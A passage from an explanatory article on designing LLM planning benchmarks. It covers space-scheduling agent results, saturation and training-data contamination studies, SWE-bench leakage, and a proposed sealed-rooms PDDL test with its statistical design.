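Many failures came from a poor approach. In latency optimization, most agents looked for a single satellite that both ground stations could see, which the Earth's curvature usually makes impossible. Only Kat Coder Pro built a working chain of satellites, in two of its five cases. In regional coverage, agents typically chose their image strips before checking where the satellites would fly. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plan first and hinted that it should consider how to divide the regions, its coverage in one case rose from 0% to 8%.

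Wang and colleagues concluded that specialized solvers do better on tasks that need exhaustive search, and that agents adapt better to unfamiliar kinds of problems. The comparison was unfair to the agents in some ways and to the solvers in others. The models were mostly cheaper ones, and the best SatNet solver had needed about 20 hours. For the other four tasks, the researchers wrote simple conventional programs, didn't tune them carefully and stopped them after about 20 minutes.

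### Stronger agents and stronger solvers

Wang and colleagues have since revised the benchmark and renamed it AstroAgentBench. It now includes seven tasks with five test cases each, newer models and much better solvers. Agents can also check their schedules with a program before submitting them.

| Task | Measure | Best agent | Best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | value of completed requests | 70.8% | 75.8% |
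| SatNet | unmet demand (lower is better) | 0.234 | 0.302 |
| SPOT-5, photograph selection | profit, in thousands of points | 115.3 | 112.3 |
| Stereo imaging | image quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.689 | 0.961 |
| Regional coverage | weighted area covered | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Revisit constellation | average longest gap (lower is better) | 6.8 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Relay constellation | demand served | 93.5% | 93.3% |

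Both January conclusions now look doubtful. GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex, beat the published solvers on SatNet, which was supposed to favour exhaustive search. In stereo imaging, where the conventional programs had found no valid pairs, the best solver now covers 97% of targets and clearly beats every agent. The cases and rules have changed, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable, but the earlier zeros were probably due to weak programs.

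With five cases per task, small differences mean little. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's stereo quality runs from 0.34 to 0.94.

### What exact constraints don't fix

The space tasks largely answer the objection that realistic problems are too loosely defined. A program checks whether a schedule is possible and calculates how good it is, and the tasks include limited resources and competing goals. A low score can still have little to do with planning.

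Claude Opus 4.6 covered no area in the regional coverage task. It wrote long schedules but used the field name "roll_angle_deg" where the instructions required "roll_deg", so the scoring program found no actions in them. It still received 21 points out of 100, because the combined score also rewards schedules that use few actions and keep the batteries charged. The weights in that score reflect a judgement about what matters.

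Kimi K2.6 scored almost zero in stereo imaging because it reversed the sign of one camera angle, which put its images on the wrong side of the satellite's path. The instructions didn't make clear which direction was positive. When the researchers flipped the sign and left the rest of the schedule alone, coverage rose from 2% to 89% in one case and from 1% to 97% in another. As with the travel days in Natural Plan, a convention had hidden most of what the model could do, but here the researchers could measure the effect by correcting that one error.

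## What the cases show about designing planning tests

The table below compares the tests from the previous sections, which all change or replace familiar Blocksworld problems to make planning scores informative again. The third column uses the four kinds of leakage from the first section: instances, their solutions, whole domains, and procedures that solve every instance.

| Case | What is new | Leakage it blocks | How answers are checked | Adjustable difficulty | What stays ambiguous |
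|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, 600 small problems | nothing since 2022 | none now | VAL, sometimes after a language model translates the answer | only with the generator | whether success comes from planning, a learned rule or recall |
| Mystery Blocksworld | names | plans and domain files in the usual words | VAL | as in the original | whether a drop comes from lost memory, lost meaning or extra work |
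| Competition tasks | instances | instances and solutions | VAL | yes | whether the model worked out the procedure or remembered it |
| Very large Blocksworld | instances and size | instances and solutions | validator and a formula for the shortest length | yes | whether the model lost track or ran out of room |
| Hard puzzles | size | long solutions, but not the procedure | simulator | yes, but more moves can be easier | whether planning, execution or the output limit failed |
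| Countdown | numbers and targets | instances and solutions, if the numbers vary enough | redoing the arithmetic | yes, but not just by adding numbers | whether new puzzles are unfamiliar or simply harder |
| ACPBench Hard and CoPE | question or constraint | memorized plans | stored answers, a planner, VAL | partly | whether format, token limit or a misread sentence caused the failure |
| Travel and space | domain | most kinds, until publication | scripts and simulators, sometimes a language model | partly | whether planning failed, or finding facts and following conventions |

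A model can pass most of these tests by applying a learned procedure. Countdown is an exception, and a new domain helps as long as nobody has published a method for solving it.

The last column shows a trade-off. It is hard to tell why a model succeeds on easy, familiar tests, and why it fails on hard, unfamiliar ones. A single score can't answer both questions, so a good planning test needs several parts whose results can be checked against one another.

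### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues classified 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, using a saturation index. They define a saturated benchmark as one where scores are both tightly bunched and near the ceiling, but the index measures only the bunching because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets 0.99 out of 1 on the index, although the best models score only about 79% on it. The 29 benchmarks therefore probably include some that models are still far from mastering.

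According to the abstract, expert curation made benchmarks more resistant to saturation, but keeping test data private did not. The evidence that expert curation helps is weak. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. In the paper's joint analysis, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. One of the paper's examples of a lasting expert-written test is ARC-AGI, which the AIMS database already lists as saturated.

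Even age has only a modest effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the index is 0.93 for a test with 100 questions and 0.47 for one with 10,000. Larger tests separate models better because more questions reduce sampling error, which is true of any benchmark.

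The finding on secrecy is weaker still. With only four private benchmarks among the 60, a simple count of saturated benchmarks could not have shown that secrecy works, however well it worked. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time, so even if no private benchmark had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

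Secrecy also keeps models from training on the answers, which makes a high score more believable even after the test saturates.

### Near-duplicates in training data

Even a private test offers limited protection if the training data contain very similar problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) searched for near-duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. It counts a training example as a near-duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even when the wording is completely different.

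The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of training data, including everything from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They converted the text into numerical vectors that place similar texts close together, looked up the closest matches for each test problem and had a language model judge them. They found near-duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. None of the filters they tried, including several that developers use to clean training data, removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

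Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on near-duplicates affects scores. After Olmo 3 trained on near-duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic experiment, where near-duplicates made up 500 of 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after training on clean data. The researchers call a gain shallow generalization when it extends to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

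The 10 to 11 points are not a general estimate of how much benchmark scores are inflated. The "realistic" rate of near-duplicates comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no natural near-duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training. The effect also varied by benchmark. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles and the closest of these tests to planning, near-duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost nine points. On MBPP, the gains carried over to a related benchmark.

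Any two Blocksworld instances are near-duplicates in the sense that the same rule solves both. New instances from a public generator are like the unseen half of MuSR, and a model that has trained on the domain may do well on them without having become better at planning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A newly written planning domain could be the control for Blocksworld.

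In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after finding evidence of leakage. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. Engineers also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems may therefore have accounted for most of the remaining room for improvement.

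OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of them have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes.

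### Should tests simply become harder?

One response to leakage and saturation is to build much harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old design for reasoning tests obsolete. That design used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within hours. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features. A test could use pictures, take much longer, require human judges or go beyond what experts can do. In one informal example, Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%.

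Katz and colleagues discuss this response in their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue that research on planning with language models should adopt the methods that planning researchers have developed over decades, including problem generators, independent validators and comparisons under equal resources. The strongest opposing view they consider is that contamination is inevitable. On this view, nobody can guarantee that models haven't seen a well-known test, because they train on much of the public internet. It would therefore be better to use new, changing and more realistic tasks that models can't solve from memory.

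Katz and colleagues accept much of this and also want fresh instances. But they object that harder tests often lose reliable checking, because a language model or a subjective judgement replaces the validator. Harder tests also tend to mix abilities such as reading, searching for information, using tools and planning, so a low score doesn't show which one failed.

The cases support both warnings. The language model that graded Natural Plan gave the same set of answers scores that varied by 12 points. In TravelPlanner, much of GPT-4's failure came from searching a database rather than from planning. A model may likewise fail the IKEA task because it can't see the parts properly.

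But a test can be hard without either fault. A Countdown puzzle with ten numbers is quick to check and requires only arithmetic and search. Epoch AI's fourth option also avoids the first fault, since it includes open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify, and optimization problems where models can keep improving on the best human result. A planning version could require a shorter plan than anyone has found for a large instance, and a validator would only have to check the plan and count its steps. Katz and colleagues' objection is therefore a good argument against particular ways of making tests harder, and the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

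Their evidence that leakage inflates planning scores is also weaker than they suggest. They cite the Countdown study, which three of them wrote, but its new, unfamiliar puzzles may also have been harder than the public ones.

### Fresh instances and unfamiliar domains

Generating fresh instances is the easiest safeguard, since generators exist for over 60 PDDL domains. Fresh instances rule out recalled solutions, as the new competition tasks did, but researchers need to inspect what the generator produces. Debnath and colleagues found solutions for 126 of their generated Blocksworld instances, and in 15 of these the goal was already true at the start, so an empty plan would pass. Katz and colleagues point out another problem. If a test has up to 20 blocks but no plan longer than ten steps, a solution can move at most five blocks, and the extra blocks add little to the test.

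Only an unfamiliar domain can show whether a model works out a method for itself, and new domains are still rare in these tests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses five domains, two of which the researchers wrote themselves. The model reads each task in English, and its actions are checked for validity against a hidden PDDL version. The researchers have released all five domains, so future models may train on them.

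A new domain can also be too easy, as Spanner would be even if it had never been published. Before using a new domain, designers should therefore try to write a short program that solves every instance without search.

### Difficulty and baselines

In both River Crossing and Countdown, some large instances are easier than some smaller ones, even though researchers often use size as a measure of difficulty.

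A better measure is an estimate, used by planners, that ignores everything actions undo. In the study by Debnath and colleagues, this estimate's rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.93 over three domains, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had built for this purpose. But the study included only problems that a simple search could solve in at most 12 steps, and the estimate overlooks dead ends like those in Spanner.

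A problem's difficulty for a planner can also differ from its difficulty for a language model. In the same study, Qwen 2.5-72B solved almost none of the Logistics problems, whether they required short or long plans. Designers should also test each level on a few current models. A level is most useful if the best models solve roughly 20% to 80% of its problems.

Every score also needs at least two baselines: a classical planner, to show how hard the problems are for general search, and a simple procedure, to show how far one can get without search. For PlanBench's small problems, the simple procedure is the two-stage rule, which would score 100%. CoPE still lacks such a baseline.

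The baseline planner has to suit the comparison and have enough time to run. Katz and colleagues warn against comparing a system that accepts any valid plan with a planner that guarantees a shortest one, because the planner spends most of its effort proving that no shorter plan exists. A weak baseline can also mislead, as it did for stereo imaging in the first version of the space benchmark.

### Checking answers, and problems without a solution

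Mechanical validation has held up better than any other principle, but a program can only check the rules its author gave it. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also ran automatically, and many rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the problem description never mentioned. Natural Plan had a similar flaw because it didn't explain its rule about travel days.

Test designers need to check the wording of each problem as well as the answer. Katz and colleagues report that an early version of AutoPlanBench, which uses a language model to translate PDDL into English, translated the action "get-pop", meaning to get a soda, as getting the population of an object. One safeguard is to have people who didn't write the test solve a sample of the problems using only the prompt.

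Tests should also include some problems that are proven to have no solution, and the prompt should allow that answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included two unsolvable tasks and eight solvable ones in each domain. The four models they tested recognized unsolvable tasks in less than 10% of attempts and almost never called a solvable task unsolvable. One of the models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. GPT-5.6 has since refused nearly all the impossible travel requests in TREK.

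Researchers have to report both how often a model fails to identify unsolvable problems and how often it rejects solvable ones. A model that labels every problem unsolvable would get all the unsolvable ones right. One that identifies 60% of unsolvable problems but also rejects 50% of solvable ones is barely better than random guessing.

### What renamed versions can add

Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed domains are suitable for testing language models, because meaningless or misleading names can make the problem itself confusing. QwQ's results in Mystery Blocksworld support this doubt, since its score depended heavily on which new names the researchers chose.

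Renamed versions are still worth keeping because they show how much a model relies on helpful names, provided that the instances and the prompt format stay the same. To draw conclusions about memory, researchers also need a renamed version of an unfamiliar domain as a control.

### Budgets and repeated runs

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what resources were used to get it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a validator can pick out the plan that works. This is a legitimate way to build a planning system, but its score isn't comparable with one from a single attempt. Katz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report time, memory, retries and the number of calls to the model and its tools.

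Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six ways of prompting and found that the more elaborate ones used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain. Their best combination solved 78% of the 40 solvable tasks. With one attempt per task, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 62% to 88%, so many smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

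Repeating problems shows how much a score depends on luck, but adding new problems usually reduces the error more. Suppose a model solves half of 100 problems, and half of the variation in its results comes from differences between problems and half from luck. With one attempt at each problem, the standard error is 5.0 points. Five attempts at each would lower it to 3.9 points, while using the same 500 attempts on 500 different problems would lower it to 2.2. A sensible compromise is to attempt most problems once and repeat a smaller set.

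### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. The decision should depend on where the scores cluster. If the best models all score near 100% and the few failures are real mistakes by the models, designers can retire the test. If the scores cluster at 80%, designers should first look for faulty problems, as OpenAI did, and check whether the test is too small to separate the models.

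A planning test can remain useful after its coverage saturates if it also scores plan quality. For example, the satisficing track of the International Planning Competition divides the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the submitted plan, so a plan that costs twice as much as the best known one earns half a point.

### A small planning test

A test that combines these principles would use a new domain with dead ends and short plans, so that a model can fail by choosing a bad action but will seldom fail by running out of space for its output. For example, a guard has to visit certain rooms in a building, and each room seals permanently when the guard leaves it. Some doors are locked, and each key works only once.

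```
(:action walk           ; the room left behind seals for good
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (door ?from ?to) (unsealed ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (visited ?to)
               (not (at ?from)) (not (unsealed ?from))))

(:action take           ; pick up a key
  :parameters (?key ?room)
  :precondition (and (at ?room) (key-in ?key ?room))
  :effect (and (holding ?key) (not (key-in ?key ?room))))

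(:action unlock         ; use up a key to open a locked door
  :parameters (?key ?room ?next)
  :precondition (and (at ?room) (holding ?key) (locked ?room ?next))
  :effect (and (door ?room ?next)
               (not (holding ?key)) (not (locked ?room ?next))))
```

Suppose the guard starts in a hall that leads to room A. Doors connect A with B, A with C, B with C, and C with D, and the guard has to visit B and D. The route A, B, C, D works. Going from A straight to C fails, because the guard can then reach B or D but not both. Without the door between B and C, the problem has no solution.

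Even without locks, deciding whether a route exists is NP-complete, because the problem includes the Hamiltonian path problem of visiting every point in a network exactly once. Small instances can still be easy, so the generator must measure their difficulty. It plays each instance many times with random legal actions and records how often the guard succeeds. Above the lowest difficulty level, it also discards any instance the guard can solve by always heading for the nearest unvisited goal room.

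With at most 40 rooms and five keys, no plan needs more than 49 actions, or about 500 tokens at ten tokens per action. The test has five parts.

| Part | Items | Difficulty | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary Blocksworld | 50 | five blocks | the model understands the format and can write a valid plan |
| 2. Sealed rooms | 400, in four levels of 100 | random play succeeds about once in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tries | the model can plan ahead in an unfamiliar domain, up to a stated level |
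| 3. Unsolvable twins | 100 | level-two instances with one door removed | the model can tell whether a plan exists |
| 4. Faulty plans | 100 | level-four plans with one illegal action, which the model has to find | the model can apply the rules and keep track of the state |
| 5. Renamed versions | 300 | 100 level-two instances with new names, and 100 larger Blocksworld instances with old and new names | the model does or doesn't depend on familiar names |

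Part 1 is a control. A model that really solves 99% of such problems will get at least 48 of 50 right about 99% of the time, while one that solves 80% will almost never do so. If a model scores below 48, the researchers should check the prompt and the parser for problems before they interpret the other parts.

Part 2 is the main test. Its standard error is at most 5 points for each level and 2.5 points for all 400 instances. If two models' results are independent, an overall difference of 7 points would be significant, and the test would detect a true difference of 10 points about four times out of five. It can't reliably rank models that are closer than that. The researchers should also run LAMA and a complete search program on the same instances and report how many each solves in 30 minutes.

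Parts 3 and 4 help explain failures. In part 3, a complete planner has to prove that each twin is unsolvable, and the prompt for every sealed-rooms problem lets the model answer that no plan exists. The score is the share of twins the model correctly rejects minus the share of solvable level-two instances it wrongly rejects. If a model finds 95% of the illegal actions in part 4 but solves only 30% of the level-four problems, its failures probably come from choosing actions badly, since it can follow the rules.

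Part 5 compares the effect of new names in the two domains. The Blocksworld instances should be large enough that the model solves about as many of them as at level two. Short labels such as "action-1" are better than random strings because they add less work. If new names change the result on about 30% of instances in each domain, the score has to drop about 15 points more in Blocksworld than in sealed rooms for the difference to be significant. This part can therefore reveal only a strong dependence on memory. Longer Blocksworld plans also require more lookups, which could account for some of the difference.

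The model attempts each problem once, without tools, because if it could run code it could write a search program, and the test would then measure programming ability. Two more attempts at the solvable level-two problems show how much the results vary by chance. That makes 1,150 attempts, or 23 million tokens at 20,000 each. The report on the results should give the token limit, reasoning effort, tokens used and number of answers cut off by the limit.

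The designers retire a level when the best models from three developers each solve at least 95 of 100 fresh instances, and the generator then adds a harder level. The domain itself won't last as long, because the designers have to write another once models may have trained on it. Sealed rooms can then replace Blocksworld as the familiar domain in part 5.
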